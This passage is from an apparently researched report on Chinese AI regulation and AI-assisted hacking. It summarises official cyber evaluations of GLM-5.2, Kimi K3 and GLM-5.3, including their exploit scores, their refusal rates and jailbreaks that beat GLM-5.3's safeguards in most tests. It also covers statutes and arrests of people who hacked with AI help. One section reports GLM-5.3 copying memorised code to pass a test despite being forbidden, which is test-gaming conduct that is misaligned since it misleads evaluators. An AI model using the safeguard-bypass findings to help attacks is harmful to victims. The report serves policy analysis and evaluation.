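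The individual hacker, surnamed Liu, resembles Lin, the student who wants to rob a delivery company. In February 2026, Liu learned that a brand of server had a serious flaw, collected the addresses of many such servers and wrote a script to attack them and take data. The police don't say whether Liu used AI to write the script. They traced the attack to Liu's home broadband after the owner of one server complained that it was jammed, so they didn't need a model provider to notice anything.

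### Inspections of services that had already filed

The police also inspected filed and registered AI services around the country during 2026. On 6 December, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026) warned companies in *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of security. It told anyone who offers the public a service to register and assess that service separately, even if it is built on a filed model. Many firms had assumed that the model's filing covered whatever they built on it.

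Faisal reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 services had not carried out the multi-level protection scheme, under which operators in China grade their systems by importance and secure them accordingly. The bureau didn't disclose how many services it inspected. If it inspected all 2,200 on the CAC's lists, about 9% failed, but the true rate is probably higher because it may have inspected fewer.

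Some of the flaws make misuse easier, although the police were mainly concerned with the security of the services. Inspectors found interfaces without authentication or limits on the number of requests, and models that leaked API keys. Lin could use an interface without authentication, or a leaked key, without giving his phone number. Without a limit on requests, his agent could send thousands an hour. China has required identity checks since 2023, but some services that completed the official procedure evidently leave ways around them.

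The bureau's main criticism was that most operators still focus their protections on making models "say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话) and lack verifiable controls over where outputs and data go. This is predictable, because companies prepare for a filing test built around 31 risks that mostly concern content.

The bureau recommended, among other remedies, that providers identify the intent behind high-risk requests and block them, and check the purpose of sensitive ones. This is the closest Chinese officials have come to asking providers to treat Lin as a vetted-access programme would. But the bureau did not define a high-risk request or mention hacking as an example. It named no company and announced no penalties, though it warned that if a company can't prove it carried out a safety policy, that policy may count against the company in a later inspection.

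### What a register reveals

Outsiders can look up companies in the public registers but learn little about safety from them. The older register, which lists algorithms and began in 2022, had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Pi and colleagues classify about 87% of the entries as generative AI. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and a filing number, but the regulator does not publish the company's self-assessment or technical details. The CAC releases the entries in batches of Word documents, which readers have to download and combine before searching them.

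Although each entry contains little information, the entries are useful in aggregate. Pi and colleagues used them to show that registrations surged from mid-2023 and that 76% of the organisations had registered a single algorithm, while Tencent had registered 33 and DeepSeek only two. DeepSeek's first registration appeared in June 2024, seven months before the model that made the company famous. An investor or a foreign diplomat can learn something about the industry from these records, but a hospital can't use them to find out which models will write an exploit.

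The British government's register covers its own algorithms rather than those of private companies. Departments must describe what a tool does, what data it uses and what risks it carries, and they publish the full entry. But no regulator reviews the entries, and departments face no formal consequences for failing to register a tool. By 2025 the register had about 80 entries.

One register entry describes a police tool for predicting domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors, and in it the police promise an impact assessment before they use the tool. By 2025 they had not added the assessment, and readers could learn only from other sources that the tool was on hold. Still, the entry was detailed enough for outsiders to notice that the assessment was missing. If a Chinese company left out an assessment, outsiders could not tell from its public entry, which would look the same as every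 other company's.

The Chinese system is stronger in other ways, because a company can't lawfully launch without its filing number and officials can demand documents that the public never sees. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify those documents or whether they have the capacity to do so. The fictional start-up Yunhe would have the same public entry whether its model refused or answered every request for an exploit.

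### The count of 857 releases

Companies could publish what the register leaves out. The Californian research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often they do so for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

Analysts could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of 857 releases (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. The analysts found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not count as a published safety result for a specific model.

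According to SecurityLab (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a release counted only if there were concrete results for that version of the model on harmful answers, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Sixteen models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. These 16 and the other nine leave six of the 31 unaccounted for, perhaps because the analysts couldn't date the results. A 42-day delay is serious for an open-weight model because anyone who wants the weights can download them before the results appear.

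The term "risk assessments" overstates what the nine results contain. Only four of them described how the model behaves when people ask for harmful things. SecurityLab reports that only three documents covered the ability to carry out cyberattacks or to help with biological threats, and that the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment. So for 857 releases, at most three public documents covered how well Chinese models can hack.

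The count covers only published results, and companies may have tested privately. It also gives every release the same weight, although a language model from 2021 could not have broken into anything. This matters less than it might, because 93% of the reasoning models, which are newer and much more capable, had no published results either. The lack of a matching count for American companies in either account of the study is a more serious problem. Without one, the figures show that Chinese companies publish little, but not how unusual that is.

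Counting companies instead of releases gives a somewhat more favorable picture, because a company with fifty minor releases and one careful report then counts as having disclosed. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three of the same companies, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI, joined 17 others in pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish their safety frameworks and hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three has published a framework. Western companies have broken the pledge too, since eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework.

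Seventeen Chinese companies made a pledge in December 2024 that includes a clause on managing "security vulnerabilities", but the term appears to mean flaws in the companies' own systems.

An updated version came out in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, launched that February, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Five more companies signed. Under the new text, signatories should strengthen their assessment of abuse "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Hacking would fit that description, but each company can decide whether it does.

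Only the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets out specific thresholds for cyber offence. It is an example for developers to adopt, and it binds only companies that do so. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. According to that comparison, American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not yet adopted it systematically.

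Companies can also easily withdraw such promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The Chinese pledges are harder to assess than Anthropic's was, because a company that never publishes its thresholds can change them without outsiders noticing.

### Whether few hacking cases mean that the rules work

The absence of hacking cases against providers is evidence of the Chinese system's success only if officials would have found failures and published them. A defender of the system could argue that identity checks frighten off people like Lin and trained refusals stop most of the rest, so regulators have little to punish. This is plausible for casual users, who have a lot to lose and little patience.

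Suppose 1,000 people a month ask Yunhe's model for help with a break-in. The CAC would probably publish no cases whether Yunhe's staff blocked all of these requests or noticed none. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need to know how many requests Yunhe blocked, how many accounts it closed for hacking and how many users it reported to the authorities under the Interim Measures, but the official totals include none of these numbers.

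Chinese police handled more than 1,900 criminal hacking cases between January and early July 2026, about ten a day. If hackers had used a Chinese chatbot in only one in a hundred of those cases, officials would have had about 19 occasions to ask why the provider hadn't noticed.

One explanation is that regulators don't look for this kind of misuse. The evidence for this is fairly good, because neither the standard filing test nor the 2025 campaign named hacking. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials began building a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026 to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Officials can move fast when they see a danger to the state's own data. Zhang and colleagues report that when the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central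 regulators quickly restricted it at state firms and agencies. The regulators worried that it would leak or delete the user's data, not that the user would attack somebody else with it.

Officials may also settle cases privately, as they do with internet companies in general. Beijing Daily reported that the police summoned companies 108 times and sent 76 warning letters in the first half of 2026, but it named none of the recipients. New police inspection rules that took effect on 1 October provide for correction orders and reminder letters as well as penalties, and require officers to keep trade secrets confidential, according to Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). Yunhe could receive a warning letter about exploit code without the public ever learning of it. Still, the bureau's December statement described the common faults of AI services without naming any company. If inspectors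 had often found services helping with hacking, the statement could have mentioned it in the same way.

Alternatively, the CAC may leave hackers to the police, which would be sensible because breaking into a computer is a crime and the CAC has no detectives. In that case, the CAC's silence would be almost meaningless as evidence about misuse. The police totals don't provide that evidence either, since they don't show how many hackers used AI or how many investigations began with a report from a model provider.

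All of these explanations may be partly right. The first has the most direct support, because it is based on what officials chose to test and target.

The best defense of the Chinese system is that its unpublished assessments may be stricter than its public documents. Pi and colleagues found that companies filing a large model go through repeated consultations and tests with local CAC offices, although no rule explicitly provides for this. Officials could ask about exploits in those sessions. There is also good reason to keep some results secret, because publishing the fact that a model writes working exploits would help Lin choose which model to use. The results of the hacking tests that DeepSeek reportedly ran may be an example.

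But secrecy is a better reason to withhold details than to withhold everything. Yunhe could announce that an outside laboratory had tested its model for hacking ability, and which safeguards it added afterwards, without helping anyone attack a hospital. The police inspections also weaken the reply, because inspectors who could look inside services that had completed the official procedure found unprotected interfaces. This doesn't prove that the hidden model tests are lax, but it is a poor sign if officials let through services that lack a working login.

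Competition gives companies a further reason to test less. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese laboratories keep raising their models' benchmark scores during the months that American ones spend on testing before release. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, and a company can test while it trains. Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves by downloading the weights and asking for an exploit.

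## Laboratory tests of what Chinese models will do

Since 2025, government institutes and security firms outside China have run Chinese models on their own servers and told them to attack software and simulated networks. If China's rules had led developers to keep these models from hacking, the models should either be bad at it or refuse.

Testers have to measure ability and willingness separately. A benchmark score measures how well a model does a task when it doesn't refuse, and a refusal rate measures how often it refuses. If a model doesn't give Lin, the student who wants to rob a delivery company, a working exploit, it may be unable or unwilling to write one. The difference matters to Lin because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing but can't easily add a skill it lacks. China's provider rules are more likely to affect willingness, since the filing test counts bad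 answers and doesn't limit a model's skill.

### How well the models attack

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and programming tasks than DeepSeek's best. Those models are now obsolete, but CAISI has tested newer Chinese models in much the same way.

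Many of the 2026 figures come from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. A program then runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points, with a few for crashing V8 and all 16 for running any code the attacker chooses.

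On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

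AISI, the British institute, measured the same lag with its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the models on 70 short problems, some that a data analyst could solve and others that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On longer attacks through simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of early and mid-2025. It cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

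Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July and did better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in 6 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

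These results don't look like the effect of a rule against hacking. If Chinese companies were holding back their models' hacking skills, the models should lag further behind in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking. Its hacking abilities matched those of an American model from February 2026, while its general abilities matched those of one from December 2025. A shortage of chips or a later start could explain a general lag.

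The models are also cheap, which matters to someone like Lin. AISI estimated that a full-length run through the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### How often they refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking in two ways and got opposite results. It first wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

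In CAISI's 2025 tests, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The two results show that a Chinese company can train an open-weight model to refuse blunt requests, but they don't prove a trend, because they come from different companies' models and different questions.

The testers then had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, for up to 300 turns each. It never refused. These tasks call for working exploits but state no criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 would therefore probably refuse Lin if he said he wanted to steal customer records, but help him if he gave it a flawed program and asked for an exploit.

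Other testers got similar results on such tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's requests, mainly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but AISI overcame these refusals with little effort. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the British and American tests.

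The comparison with American models is slightly unfair, because much of the American models' resistance comes from classifiers that run alongside them on the provider's computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so it did not test any filters that Z.ai applies to its hosted service. Lin, who would log in to that service with his phone number, might meet more resistance than CAISI did. Rafael, the thief in São Paulo, can download the same weights CAISI tested and remove the remaining refusals.

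### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. The company had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, in which the model is rewarded for solving practice tasks. Some of these tasks were to find flaws. Z.ai wrote in the model card, the page published with the weights, that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as this training expanded.

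Z.ai's own scores were high, especially for finding flaws.

| Z.ai's tests | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for flaws in V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Complete up to 869 exploit tasks | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
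| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

It is slightly unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. The model card lists the scores under Fable 5, the public version, while Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute them to Mythos 5, the restricted one. Mythos 5 is more plausible for the exploit tests, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which scored only 40% on ExploitBench in the same table.

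GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though both have about 750 billion parameters, well below the 2 trillion in China's draft export controls. A regulator who relies on a model's size could miss such a gain.

Z.ai first gave selected partners access to the model and promised to widen the group gradually. It had already tested the model with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS, and many had gone unnoticed for years.

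The company said it would screen risky requests, monitor what the model did and train it to reject malicious tasks, while still allowing bug fixing, teaching and authorised security tests. Only verified users would be able to use the most sensitive functions, through a "trusted access" programme. This closely resembles the vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, and it could work the same way on Z.ai's hosted service.

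Only one of these safeguards, the trained refusals, came with the weights when Z.ai published them on 25 August. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for as long as they offer their most dangerous models, while Z.ai chose temporary restrictions.

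The delay was still unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

Wagner is probably right about the precedent, but Z.ai's reasons for setting it are less clear. The filing rules did not require the delay. Officials had met Z.ai and other companies over the summer to discuss limits on exporting their best models, so the company may have wanted to look responsible before the ministries decided anything. Holding a model back as too dangerous to release at once also advertises it. The partners had a head start of only eleven days, which is enough time to repair some urgent flaws, but probably not all of the more than two thousand flaws across 269 projects.

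### Z.ai's case for an open model

Z.ai argues that everyone who defends software should have good tools, including small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Under Anthropic's system, a few dozen large organisations might get Mythos 5 while a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of hospitals does not. Z.ai wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It started a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models.

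One incident supports this argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to help investigate. The safeguards on the leading American models did not distinguish the staff from attackers and blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

But Rafael gets the same tool on the same day as the volunteer. Whether the defenders gain more depends on how fast they fix the flaws they find. A large company might install a patch overnight, but a hospital may take months, and Rafael needs only one hospital that hasn't installed it yet. Z.ai's argument is strongest for software that updates itself and weakest for old equipment that nobody maintains.

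### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored. The testers read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking. They changed three settings that governed how the test program handled the model's reasoning and reran the test. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8.

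The Japanese testers' corrected score for GLM-5.3 is 52% of the maximum, close to Z.ai's 54%. A regulator who saw only their first run would have judged the model almost harmless. CAISI got about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers made one.

In the corrected Japanese run, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. The whole run would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or roughly $97 per success, which Lin could afford. These exploits alone would not get him into someone's computer, however, because the testers ran V8 on its own, without the other protections in a real browser.

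AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic's researchers found a smaller gap when they compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

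The same researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards and gave malicious hackers much greater capabilities, although they acknowledge that defenders benefit too.

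Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models and loses business if customers can download something nearly as good for less. It also chose which techniques to try, and has had the chance to prepare Claude for the kinds of attack its staff think of. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with caution, and Claude's perfect score should be given little weight. The general finding is more reliable, because testers with no model to sell also met little resistance from GLM-5.3 and other Chinese models.

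One of them was Irregular, a security research firm that tests models on long attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other, and recover when something fails. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 completed none of these scenarios. It often managed the reconnaissance or the first break-in but then lost track of the attack. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. In the three successful attacks, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network, worked on several machines at once and extracted the target data.

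That is a big improvement in about two months, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a reason for caution about a separate test, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find. In about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. It could compare the altered code with the original, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the testers forbade it.

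The table brings together the main results for the three models of 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Longer simulated attacks | Willingness to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 21–24% | Step 11 of 32 on average; none of Irregular's scenarios | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no agentic exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32% | Step 17 of 32 on average; whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
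| GLM-5.3 (August) | 52–61% | 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios | Refused none of Irregular's tasks; safeguards failed in 64–100% of Anthropic's tests |

### Political questions and requests for exploits

Chinese models behave very differently when asked about politics, a subject on which the filing test has compulsory questions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%.

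CAISI's 2025 evaluation allows a closer comparison because it tested the same family of models on both subjects. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. One of them, R1-0528, also complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. DeepSeek had evidently trained, or at least ended up with, a model that protected the Communist Party's reputation but had weak safeguards against criminal use.

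This is what one would expect if companies train their models to pass the required tests. The contrast is fairly encouraging about regulation, because it suggests that officials can change a model's behaviour when they specify what they want and check for it. The present rules are less encouraging, since officials have not asked for the same care with exploits.

Another explanation is that political questions are easier to recognise. A question about the Tiananmen Square massacre is sensitive whoever asks it, but a request for an exploit can be worded identically whether it comes from Rafael or from the hospital he wants to rob. Models would therefore probably refuse more political questions than hacking requests even if regulators cared equally about both.

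Some refusals are also more likely than others to lose the company customers. Hardly any programmer outside China will cancel a subscription because GLM-5.3 avoids a question about Taiwan, but one who can't get help with a security bug might. Z.ai sells its models mainly as tools for programmers, so it would have a reason to keep them helpful with security work even if the filing test included hacking. Some of the political behaviour may come from the Chinese text that the models learn from, much of which was already censored, rather than from deliberate training.

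The American models' behavior is the hardest to explain by rules alone. No American law requires Anthropic to make Claude refuse exploit work, yet SaferAI could not finish its benchmark because Opus 4.7 refused so often. European rules may account for part of this, since Anthropic has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers help with hacking. But fear of scandal and the company's own views about risk probably matter more. GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, although the filing test does not name hacking, so companies evidently train some refusals that no regulator has asked for.

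So the contrast is good evidence that the Chinese rules have done little about hacking, and weaker evidence that tougher rules would do much more. The best way to find out would be to add hacking questions to the filing test and compare the models that companies trained before and after the change. If GLM-6 refused agentic exploit tasks that GLM-5.3 accepted, and models outside the filing system did not change, the new rule would explain much of the difference. Even then, the refusals would mainly restrain Lin on the hosted service, since Rafael could still remove them from the weights.

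### From a test to an attack

Laboratory tests measure what a model allows, not what people do with it. The simulated company network has no defenders, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, and that flaw may have appeared in the model's training data. A hacker breaking into a real company has to find a target, get past its defences and avoid the police.

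Real misuse can therefore fall well short of what the test scores suggest. In June, around the time of GLM-5.2's release, the exploits that security researchers had seen AI write for real attacks were still poor, and attackers lacked the skill to match their ambitions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

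The lack of a known attack weakens the case somewhat, since the warnings in August and September were urgent. But a month is a short time for someone to plan an attack and for others to discover and trace it. Investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and Z.ai receives no logs from a copy that runs on Rafael's rented server. The lack of a known attack is better evidence against an immediate catastrophe than against a steady increase in ordinary break-ins.

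Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Japan's institute warns that an attacker can change the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, so a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't make the special effort that a determined hacker would make to get the best out of them.

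## Prosecutions, and studies of whether punishment deters hackers

Whether the criminal law stops Lin depends mostly on whether he expects someone to catch him.

### What Chinese law forbids

China punishes lesser hacking under the Cybersecurity Law and serious hacking under the Criminal Law. In CSET's translation, Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 27 before the 2025 amendment) forbids anyone to break into other people's networks, disrupt them or steal data from them. It also bans supplying intrusion tools and knowingly helping attackers, including by selling them advertising or payment services. If the conduct falls short of a crime, the police can detain the offender for up to five days and impose a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In more serious cases, the limits rise to fifteen days and 1 million yuan. The police impose these penalties without a prosecutor or a trial (Nie,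 2026, *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*).

Under Article 285 of China's Criminal Law, translated on China Justice Observer, breaking into a computer used for state affairs, defence or advanced science carries up to three years in prison, even if the intruder takes nothing. Breaking into any other computer is an offence under the article only if the intruder also takes data or seizes control, and the circumstances are "serious". The maximum sentence is then three years, or seven if the circumstances are "extremely serious". People who supply tools for intrusion face the same penalties. Article 286 punishes deleting data, disrupting systems and spreading viruses with up to five years in prison, or at least five in the worst cases. Under Article 287, the ordinary articles on fraud and theft apply when those crimes are committed by computer. Two later additions punish people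 who run websites for crime or knowingly provide hosting, payment or other help to online criminals.

China's highest court and prosecution office set numerical thresholds for "serious" cases, which DigiChina's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011) gives in English. An intrusion is serious if the hacker obtains ten sets of login details for financial services or 500 for other services, controls 20 computers, earns 5,000 yuan or causes 10,000 yuan of damage. Reaching five times any of these amounts puts the hacker in the higher bracket.

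If Lin steals the delivery company's customer table and sells it for 6,000 yuan, he therefore risks up to three years in prison. If he sells it for 25,000 yuan, he risks three to seven years. Because of the thresholds, AI can lengthen a sentence even though the law doesn't mention AI. Lin might need weeks to take over a hundred computers by hand, but an agent that scans for one common flaw could do it overnight, putting him in the higher bracket before he had earned anything.

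A conviction also bars a hacker for life from jobs in cybersecurity management and key network operations, and a police penalty bars him for five years. The ban keeps convicted hackers away from sensitive systems, but it also rules out some of the legal work that might have kept Lin from hacking again.

### The American, British and Japanese statutes

The table gives the usual maximum prison terms for a first offence under China's Criminal Law, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and Japan's unauthorised-access law and penal code.

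| Country | Unauthorised access | Damage or disruption | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 years; 7 in especially serious cases | 5 years; at least 5 in the worst cases | Same as access |
| United States | 1 year for taking information; 5 if for profit | 10 years for serious intentional damage; life if someone dies | 1 year for trafficking in passwords |
| Britain | 2 years; 5 if the hacker intends a further crime | 10 years; 14 or life for the gravest harm | 2 years |
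| Japan | 3 years | 5 years for obstructing a business | 3 years for making or spreading a virus |

In Britain and Japan, knowingly logging in to a computer without permission is itself a crime. In China, the same act against an ordinary company may lead only to a few days in police detention.

None of these statutes makes the use of AI a separate offence or lists it as a reason for a longer sentence, but judges and prosecutors can still take it into account. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. US sentencing guidelines also recommend longer sentences for fraud by "sophisticated means", although a defendant could argue that asking a chatbot for help is not sophisticated.

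There is a reasonable case for leaving the statutes unchanged, since a hospital loses the same records whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. A separate offence of hacking with AI would also require prosecutors to prove that the hacker used AI, which they often couldn't do if he had run the model on his own machine and deleted it.

### People caught hacking with AI

Public cases are still rare. The earliest known in China began on 20 November 2023, when a company in Hangzhou told the police that ransomware had locked its servers and the attackers wanted about $20,000 in the cryptocurrency Tether. The police analysed the malware and the cryptocurrency addresses, and arrested two suspects in Inner Mongolia ten days later and two more in Beijing the day after, according to Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023). The suspects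 admitted writing the ransomware and using ChatGPT to improve their programs. All four had security qualifications and had worked for large internet companies, so the chatbot made skilled people faster rather than turning beginners into hackers. The article covers only the arrests, before any trial.

Feng notes in *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests* that ChatGPT was not officially available in China. The Hangzhou gang had therefore used a model outside the Chinese rules, including their identity checks, but the police still caught the gang through the ransom.

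The Japanese cases involve much less experienced people. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old unemployed man from Kawasaki with no background in computing. He had asked several free AI services questions and combined the answers into a program that could encrypt files and demand a ransom. The police found the program while investigating him for something else and knew of no victim. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for making the program.

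In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over intrusions at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had obtained a huge collection of other people's passwords and used ChatGPT to improve a program that tried them on the company's website. They then opened phone lines in the customers' names and sold the lines. In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka on suspicion of attacking the operator of an internet café chain, which had warned that data on about 7.25 million customers might have leaked. He had also used ChatGPT to work on the program he allegedly used in the attack. Family courts in Japan hear juvenile cases in private, so the public seldom learns the result.

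By 2026 attackers were using AI for more of the work. In October police in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, searched the home of a 38-year-old man who had learned programming and networking from AI. According to *AI淪為駭客最強助手！* (宋祥霖, 2026), he had built an automated system that broke into websites and took more than 230,000 personal records. Officers had noticed someone selling data from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Thailand on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. They identified him by comparing several sources of information, and sent the case to prosecutors.

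### The attacks on Korean banks

At least seven financial institutions in South Korea suffered data leaks around the end of September. Shinhan Bank lost the details of about 25,000 customers. On 7 October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the attacker was probably a private individual in Guangdong, in southern China.

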